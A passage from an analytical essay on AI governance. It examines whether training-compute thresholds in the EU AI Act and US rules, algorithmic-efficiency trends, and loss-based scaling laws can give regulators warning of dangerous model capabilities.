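Legislators have nevertheless built on this link in the EU's AI Act, which sets two compute thresholds. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains that a model trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. Its developer must then document it and respect copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

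The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). By October it was reviewing more than 30 companies' replies to requests for information about their safety measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests did not imply that any company had broken the law.

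Most American measures use a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above it, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's SB 53, which is in force, covers models above the same threshold. It also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act would use the same threshold for training, but it was still a bill in late November 2026 and its sponsors were rewriting it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

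Anthropic has circulated a rival draft that, according to the investor and former Trump adviser David Sacks, uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Sacks objects that this is about 100 times below the roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP used to train leading models, so it would eventually burden start-ups (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's published framework would soften that effect because it applies only to developers that also have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

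When Biden signed the order, the $10^{26}$ threshold was about five times the compute of GPT-4, so regulators could use it to anticipate models that did not yet exist. Three years later, if Sacks's figure is right, the leading models have used about ten times the threshold. A developer that crosses it today joins a group that regulators already know about.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter. Crossing one should bring a model to regulators' attention and make its developer pay for a proper investigation, whose results should decide which safeguards the model needs. They would allow precautions based on compute alone if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, takes nearly the same position and adds that high compute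 costs keep small companies and universities below the thresholds.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, argues that authorities can enforce a compute limit before a model exists. They can enforce a limit on hacking ability only after someone has built and tested the model, and by then thieves can steal it. A run on 100,000 chips of the kind described above would pass $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 4 days and $10^{26}$ after about 39. A regulator who learned of a 90-day run only when it passed $10^{26}$ FLOP would still have about seven weeks before it finished, and one who received the compute budget in advance would have longer.

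Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for any fixed compute threshold to work. As evidence, she notes that small models increasingly outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. She adds that nobody has justified choosing $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ operations over any other number, and that known harms such as toxic text and leaks of private data occur in models trained with far less compute.

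The examples of small models are weaker evidence than they look. Training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters, and for models of this type it is roughly six times the product of the two. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, more than the $4 \times 10^{23}$ of a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 0.4 trillion. A filter also only has to place the most dangerous models above the line, not rank all models correctly, and a small model that beats a poorly trained large one may still be far from dangerous.

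Hooker's criticism of the specific thresholds is better supported. Denain's regression shows a steady rise above $10^{24}$ FLOP, with no sign that risk begins at $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$. Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year and combining it with an index of several risk measures. A percentile would keep the number of flagged models manageable, but it would flag the same share in a year with no dangerous models as in a year with many. It could therefore be used to allocate inspectors' time but not to warn that dangerous models had appeared.

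Specialised models are a problem for every version of the filter. The Institute for Law and AI's article cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed very little compute compared with large language models. Biden's order tried to cover such systems with a separate threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The article concedes that some fields may need too little compute for any threshold to be practical.

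Training compute totals also depend on what is counted. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because refinement usually added about 1 percent to pre-training compute and at most about 14 percent. That was reasonable in 2024, but the growth of post-training has since undermined their recommendation. The EU also counts refinement and synthetic data. Neither approach counts experiments, although these take most of the R&D budget. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns from the leader's results could skip much of that cost.

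On this evidence, compute works as a filter for large general-purpose models, provided that crossing the threshold leads to inspection and the threshold stays up to date. Hooker's objections count heavily against using compute to measure how dangerous a model is, but Heim and Koessler don't propose that. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much of the serious risk comes from models that a filter would miss.

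### Domain, intent and date

Astra is a good test of what a very large run reveals. It was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. An observer who knew the size of the run could have expected a strong model. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark results ranked Astra first on the combined index, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and first in mathematics, but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Knowing about the 100,000 chips in Texas would not have revealed this pattern, and OpenAI had to test the model to learn about its hacking ability.

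Intent is even harder to infer from training compute. MegaSyn was meant to find useful drugs, which meant avoiding toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that goal and asked for the most toxic ones, the same system, with the same training compute, produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents.

Many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, but it arrived 21 months later. OpenAI also delayed Astra's release to add safety tests, once it realised how capable the model might be at hacking. Both delays came after the chips were available, and depended on research results and management decisions, which chip counts don't measure.

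## How far do better algorithms weaken the compute signal?

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Algorithmic substitution means reaching the same capability with less compute through better algorithms, data or training methods. Researchers express its speed as the factor by which the required compute falls each year. If the factor is 3, developers can match a model that took $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP with $3 \times 10^{24}$ a year later and $10^{24}$ the year after that.

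The factor determines how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date. Published estimates mostly range from 2 to 60. They vary this much partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

### Measuring the fall in compute

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress is to track the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. A researcher picks a level, such as a score of 40 on an index of benchmarks, and lists the models that have reached it. They keep only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list, and plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope of a line fitted to these points gives the factor by which the required compute falls each year.

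Another method uses a statistical model to separate the effect of compute from the effect of everything else. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ as follows:

$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ measures how much capability extra compute brings, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Suppose an earlier and a later model have the same capability, but the later one has a higher $b$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the ratio of their compute:

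$$\frac{F_1}{F_2} = \exp\left(\frac{b_2-b_1}{k}\right).$$

Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They assumed that Meta used one recipe for all sizes within a family, so that differences within a family reflect compute. The average $k$ was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of $\exp(0.297/0.168) \approx 6$ a year.

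That answer depends heavily on $k$. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Extra compute helped less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their uncertainty range across the three families is 1 to 50.

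Many discussions still start from a factor of 3, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 using language models from 2012 to 2023, counting only pre-training. After updating the data, a 2026 review by Epoch AI put the 95 percent interval for that estimate at 1.5 to 64. The estimate assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

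The highest well-known estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates how much less compute other developers need each year to match a capability that somebody has already reached. It applies the lines-on-a-graph method to models from 2023 to 2025, includes gains from post-training, and finds a separate slope for each capability level. The median is a factor of 16 a year, while an average with subjective weights gives about 60. MIRI expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

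Each line runs through only a few models. Epoch AI notes that the line for one capability level gives a factor of 30,000 a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Continued for a year, that pace would be a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. Less efficient use of compute by xAI is a more likely explanation than a fivefold improvement in algorithms within a month. Such pairs distort an average much more than a median, so the median of 16 summarizes MIRI's data better than the average of 60.

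Other evidence points to slower progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. Epoch AI's review compares GPT-3 with the much newer gpt-oss-20b, which used the same training compute and did far better on a benchmark of general knowledge. That comparison implies a factor of 2 to 5. Benchmark-based estimates can also be too high, because developers optimise newer models for the benchmarks.

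Epoch AI's best guess, counting all training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ten seems a reasonable central figure for catch-up, but the interval matters more. Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates are uncertain for models since 2024, and settling the question would require reliable estimates for those models.

### A threshold two years later

Suppose the first developer to reach some dangerous ability needs $10^{26}$ FLOP to do it. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of $r$ each year, another developer needs $10^{26}/r^t$ FLOP to reach the same ability $t$ years later.

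| Yearly factor | Where it comes from | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until $10^{25}$ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pre-training to 2023 | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 25 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, combined benchmarks | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 15 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess for all training | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 12 months |
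| 20 | MIRI, expectation for catch-up | $5.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 9 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average for catch-up | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 7 months |

With the same chips as in the earlier examples, the first developer needs 100,000 chips for about 39 days. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, a follower two years later needs 10,000 chips for about 43 days. At a factor of 20 a year, it needs 1,000 chips for 10 days, and at 60 it needs 100 chips for 11 days, which many universities could manage.

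All of these followers would fall below a fixed threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the usual American figure. The follower at a factor of 3 would just reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$, and the others would fall below it. At a factor of 60, the follower's model would even fall below $10^{23}$ FLOP, where the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

A regulator could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. At a factor of 20 a year, it would have to fall from $10^{26}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in two years. Training an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes more than that, so the lower threshold would flag many harmless models.

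The table also assumes that the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls at the same rate as the compute needed for general benchmark performance. None of the estimates measures the rate for hacking or biology, and either could be faster or slower.

### Training methods that a FLOP count handles badly

A smooth yearly factor hides how much of the recent substitution of better algorithms for compute came from a few specific training methods. Epoch AI explained in an article with writers from Google DeepMind that these methods either produce much more capability per operation than pre-training does or use compute that most counts leave out.

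Reasoning training is the clearest case of better algorithms weakening the compute signal. In this kind of post-training, a model practises solving problems step by step and learns to work longer before answering. OpenAI's o1-high was probably GPT-4o with reasoning training added. From GPT-4o to o1-high, scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 percent on MATH Level 5. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably used less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

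On Denain's trend of 12 points on GPQA for each tenfold increase in compute, 10 percent more compute would add about half a point, whereas reasoning training added 29. Part of the improvement comes from the longer answers, which shift some of the compute from training to running the model. Epoch AI's review includes another estimate, that early reasoning training gave roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency. If a developer pre-trains a model with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and spends another 10 percent on reasoning training, the official total is $2.2 \times 10^{25}$, but the model may perform like a conventional one trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$.

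The comparison assumes that o1-high was built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the semiconductor and AI research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same GPT-4o base, and that all its gains over 18 months came from post-training. If so, an observer who counted pre-training compute would have seen no change while OpenAI's models improved greatly.

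This blind spot may shrink. When Epoch AI wrote, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. A method that starts at 10 percent of pre-training compute matches it after growing tenfold, and would then show up clearly in any total that includes post-training. That total would still count an operation of pre-training and an operation of reasoning training equally, although they add different amounts of capability.

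Distillation causes a more lasting problem. A small "student" model trains on the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token, and it learns more per operation from these than from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. The total compute includes training the teacher and running it to produce the probabilities, but regulators typically count only the student's training. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, distillation also explains most of the fall in the cost of running models.

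Developers can get a similar effect with synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. In an extreme case, generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. The EU's rules count this compute, but Biden's executive order did not. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite existing text, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 learned partly from practice tasks, tools and marking schemes that other models had generated. Cases like these make data generation hard to define in law, because it is hard to say where it ends.

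The count usually omits reward models, which are separate models that grade another model's answers during training. Their quality limits what that model can learn, and a developer may generate millions of answers to train one. OpenAI's researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier".

Counting all of a company's R&D compute, which gave the right signal for GPT-5, would include the compute used for its reward models and teacher models. It would leave out the compute used for another company's teacher model, so it would understate the capability of a small developer that trains on a leading company's outputs.

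### Gains that appear only at scale

The worked example assumes that better algorithms help a small developer as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to reconstruct the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They first trained small language models and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) or the way a model represents word order. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes gave a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding estimates from the literature for other improvements, including better data, brought the total at small scale to about 76, which left most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained.

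They then trained models of several sizes to see whether any gain grew with scale, and the gain from the Transformer did. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. The Transformer, which all leading language models now use, processes many tokens in parallel. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023's models, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, gives a factor of 352.

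The other scale-dependent gain came from changing how developers divided compute between parameters and training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this gave a further factor of 3.7 at the same scale. Together the two changes give a factor of about 1,300, out of a reconstructed total factor of 3,360.

Efficiency gains multiply, so it is natural to compare them by their logarithms. On that basis, the two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain and about 72 percent of the original 22,000-fold gain. The reconstruction leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

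A compute threshold can fail even when algorithmic gains depend on scale. A new architecture that improves most at large scale lowers the compute needed for the most advanced abilities by the largest factor. A threshold based on LSTMs in 2016 would have failed badly within a few years.

Better algorithms may do little to weaken the compute signal between big inventions. Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern Transformer's advantage over LSTMs rose by 63 percent a year as training compute grew at its usual pace, although the algorithm had not changed. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer of the same period stayed constant at a factor of two. Much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore be developers getting more from existing algorithms as they add compute. If so, a follower who wants to match a current model would not get this gain, and the compute needed for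 a dangerous ability would stay roughly constant until the next big invention.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion with a scaled-down GPT-2 of 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain, whereas studies of the Transformer architecture report gains of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Some improvements do little for small models. For example, multi-query attention, which saves memory, barely helped the models on which researchers first tested it in 2019 and became important only as models grew. If the best algorithms show their benefits only at scale, finding them would take a lot of compute, as using them does, and tracking chips would give some warning of algorithmic progress too.

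DeepSeek-V3 fits this account only partly. Its final training run used 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 30.8 million on faster chips. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important improvements work best at large scale, which supports the claim that small developers could not have used them. But an observer who used compute to rank the two models by capability would have got the order wrong.

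Epoch AI replied to Gundlach and colleagues that their largest LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two scale-dependent changes would still explain most of the gain if the difference between the slopes were 25 percent larger or smaller. This check covers errors in the slope, but not the possibility that the curves bend at larger scales.

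A more serious objection is that the experiments did not vary the training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model improvements from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with data improvements from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to the much larger, better-filtered collections of 2025. On what they call a naive reading, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. Epoch AI also observes that models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains can't easily explain.

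If data is the main source of progress, compute is a weaker signal than the 88 percent implies, because a small developer can download a filtered data set or distil a larger model that it lacks the compute to train. The experiments also stop at algorithms from 2023 and leave out post-training. They are good evidence that the old factor of 3 overstates what small developers gained from better architectures, but they provide little evidence about how quickly a follower can copy a model released in 2026.

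### The first system and its followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year. This applies to the largest developers too, who can use the same improvements to move further ahead.

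When both effects operate, the developers with the most compute usually reach a new ability first, and others reach it later with less. Compute is therefore a better guide to an ability's first appearance than the worked example might suggest. A regulator who wants to catch the first system should watch the largest training runs and raise the threshold as they grow. Catching the followers would mean lowering the threshold every year, so no fixed threshold can do both.

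Even for the first system, much of the timing depends on factors other than compute. In Ho and colleagues' data, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A forecaster who considered only the growth in compute would have expected less than half of the progress. Forecasters can easily account for steady algorithmic gains, but not for sudden ones. For example, extending the trend up to September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's models, probably because reasoning training arrived.

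Compute is also a poor guide to which company will be first. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. When the gap is that small, a better training recipe can easily outweigh a larger training run.

The spread to followers is easier to foresee, because the first system serves as a warning. Once testers have found the ability in one model, they know exactly what is going to spread. A follower with training compute $F$ will reach it after a delay of

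$$t=\frac{\ln(F_0/F)}{\ln r}$$

years, where $F_0$ is the compute that the first developer used. For a follower with a hundredth of the compute, the delay is two years at Epoch AI's best guess of a factor of 10. At the ends of its interval, 50 and 2, the delay is 14 months and 6.6 years. A test of the leading model thus gives a precise warning about the ability and a vague one about the date. The compute count tells a regulator who could follow, and the uncertainty about algorithms limits how well anyone can say when.

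Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that if algorithms keep improving, a government that wants to ban dangerous training must keep lowering its compute limit. Eventually the necessary compute will fit in clusters too small to monitor, and at the extreme a single consumer GPU would be enough. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, concludes that a lasting ban would also have to restrict some AI research. He thinks the loss of a compute limit through algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because developers will still know the better methods.

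The delay formula, like the basic version of Pilz and colleagues' model, assumes that all developers have the same algorithms and that each can use only models it has trained itself. A company that keeps its methods secret lengthens the delay, and a developer that publishes a model's parameters removes it. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but that anyone with a copy can run it on a few. The formula also doesn't apply to narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which took about $10^{20}$ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year.

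## Does a falling training loss predict particular abilities?

Training loss reflects the gains from better algorithms and data that a FLOP count misses.

Loss is also easier to forecast than anything else on the causal chain. Hoffmann and colleagues published the usual formula in 2022. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, the loss is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

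The first term, $E$, is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain after an infinitely large run because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra error from having too few parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra error from training on too little text. Researchers fit the constants to experiments. Epoch AI uses 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$.

A run takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between parameters and text. With the best division, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small-Scale Experiments*, the loss above $E$ depends only on compute, $C$:

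$$L-E\;\propto\;C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With Epoch AI's constants, the exponent is about $-0.154$, so ten times more compute removes 30 percent of the excess loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.95 nats per token, of which 1.70 is irreducible. Training with ten times the compute would lower the loss to about 1.88, and a hundred times the compute would lower it to about 1.82.

Training loss falls predictably partly because it is an average over a huge number of tokens, so lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out. Training also directly minimizes it. A benchmark has far fewer questions, and training improves its score only indirectly, if at all.

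The forecasts still have limits. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. With only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no law, and the formula became accurate only at 256 combinations. It then extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, fits to different samples of runs diverged because they gave different estimates of $E$, which is hard to estimate until the loss starts to level off.

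### Forty-six tasks

Warning of dangerous abilities requires forecasting abilities as well as loss, because predicting text well does no harm in itself. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how loss relates to abilities. It uses results that Gadre and colleagues published for language models of many sizes, trained on standard collections of web text such as C4 and RedPajama. Each model attempted 46 tasks, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, with a few examples in the prompt.

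If loss $L$ predicts a task well, the task score $y$ should follow a simple curve such as $y = a\,e^{cL} + b$, which a forecaster can extend to lower losses. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent) came close to following such a curve. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five patterns.

| Pattern | As loss falls, the score | Consequence for a warning based on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | gets worse | The alarm sounds as the ability fades |
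| Nonmonotonic | changes direction | Small models point the wrong way |
| Noisy | improves with a lot of scatter | The date is very uncertain |
| Trendless | shows no clear direction | Loss carries no usable signal |
| Breakthrough | stays flat, then rises steeply | Small models give no hint of the rise |

The 39 percent figure is rough because Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a predictable task, so another team might count a few more or fewer. The result also depends on the experimental setup. Magnusson and colleagues tested ten of the same tasks with different models and question formats. CommonsenseQA scores, which had changed direction in the first study, followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ looked trendless in the second study only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the tests rather than the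 models.

The text used to measure loss can change which models look better. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama looked better on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on a collection of computer code, the order reversed. An outsider comparing two companies by loss could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the text used.

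Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies may share biases and that their conclusion applies to current practice. Better methods might make these forecasts reliable, just as training neural networks was once difficult and is now routine. The 39 percent figure can't be taken as the chance of forecasting a dangerous ability, because the tasks are ordinary language tests and dangerous abilities may behave differently.

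### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The breakthrough pattern worries safety researchers most. Wei and colleagues drew attention to it in 2022, calling it "emergent abilities". According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they define an ability as emergent if models score at chance level up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Their examples include multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that dangerous abilities might arrive this way as models scale up.

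In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric creates many of the apparent jumps in ability. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability 0.6, and its errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6 percent. This rises to 2.8 percent at 0.7 per digit, 11 percent at 0.8, 35 percent at 0.9 and 60 percent at 0.95. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the skill improves steadily. If the model gets credit for each correct digit instead, the score rises steadily too.

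A tester who tracks a measure that improves smoothly can get early warning of an ability that appears suddenly on all-or-nothing tests. But harm often depends on complete success. Software that attacks a bank's servers usually fails if one step is wrong, so the ability to carry out a working attack would still arrive abruptly. To forecast it from the smooth measure, the tester would have to know how many steps must go right, which is mostly guesswork for a real attack.

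Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size that differed only in their random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. The probability that the model gave to the correct next token, which is a smooth metric, still jumped from near zero between one saved checkpoint and the next.

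The timing of the jump depended partly on chance. Models of the same size could learn the task at quite different points in training, and some smaller ones never learned it. All ten models learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it uses for a prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too.

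An artificial task suggests how abrupt learning can produce a smooth loss curve. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer model to predict 16 output bits, each of which depended on three input bits. The total loss fell in steps, and at each step the model learned the rule for one output. Ordinary text contains a vast number of patterns, so if a model learns them at different times, the steps should blend into a smooth curve. The total loss would then be easy to forecast, even though it would still be hard to forecast when the model will learn a particular pattern. Extending this result to ordinary text is an inference from a toy task, and the Pythia models are tiny by current standards.

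If luck matters in the same way at the frontier, even a developer that knows its training recipe and final loss exactly can only estimate the probability that a new ability will appear. It will usually train only one very large model, and models of the same size differ most in the abilities just coming within reach, which are the ones that most need a warning. Signals inside the model may give better warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), an internal precursor gave an earlier alarm than the best possible loss threshold on four of five test suites.

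### Where multiple-choice scores lose the signal

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, and their scores are hard to forecast for a more mundane reason. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced each step in calculating scores for five model families and twelve benchmarks.

To score a multiple-choice question, an evaluator takes the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next, and divides it by the total probability of the listed options. The evaluator then marks the question right if the correct option has the highest share. For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation for the initial probability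 was above 0.75 on about 90 percent of questions. After the division, this fell to 40 percent of questions, and the final step lowered the correlations further.

Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options, it is right when the other 0.6 is spread evenly, at 0.2 per wrong option, but wrong when one wrong option gets all of it. More compute usually raises the probability of the correct answer, but it also tends to raise the probability of plausible wrong ones, by very different amounts on different questions.

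A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers, and a falling loss on general text is little help in predicting them. Schaeffer and colleagues add that shifts in these probabilities need not cancel out when averaged over questions. The Brier score, a smoother metric that gives partial credit for confidence, did not restore the lost correlation, which is evidence against the idea that a better metric will always make abilities predictable. Averages over dozens of benchmarks seem to follow clearer trends, as Gadre and colleagues reported, so a loss forecast is a better guide to a model's general level than to any particular skill.

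### Equal loss, similar abilities

Loss is much more informative about abilities when the training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, plotting each one's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Checkpoints trained on the same data lay close to a single curve, with almost no difference between model sizes, training settings, or even architectures as dissimilar as the Transformer and Mamba. Changing the training data moved the models to another curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models with the same data and similar losses will perform about equally well on downstream tests.

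They measure performance by the loss on correct answers, not by accuracy. One Mamba model never beat random guessing on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve throughout. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the probability of the correct answer was highly predictable, but that predictability weakened in the steps that turned the probability into a score.

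*Small-Scale Experiments* calls the regularity the "perplexity–capability correspondence" (perplexity is $e^L$, another way of expressing loss). Lourie and colleagues mostly assume it, but they checked it on two variants of the Transformer. They plotted accuracy on a few easy benchmarks against loss, and both variants followed the same trend.

The correspondence between loss and ability makes loss a good stand-in for ability when a developer compares designs. Suppose that, for a given data set, every ability is some function $g$ of the loss. If one design reaches each loss with less compute than another, it also reaches each level of ability with less compute, whatever $g$ looks like, so the developer can choose the better design without testing abilities.

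A forecaster, by contrast, needs to know $g$ at losses that no model has reached yet. The correspondence allows an ability to stay at zero down to a loss of 1.85 and appear at 1.84. Once one model has passed that point and testers have found the ability, a developer that retrains on the same data can expect it at about the same loss. The first model's developer has no such warning, and competitors rarely use the same data.

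The random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with a strict correspondence between loss and ability, since their models shared their data and presumably had similar losses. Both results can be right if loss closely predicts average performance over many questions but only loosely predicts single skills. That would be a serious weakness in using loss to warn of one dangerous skill.

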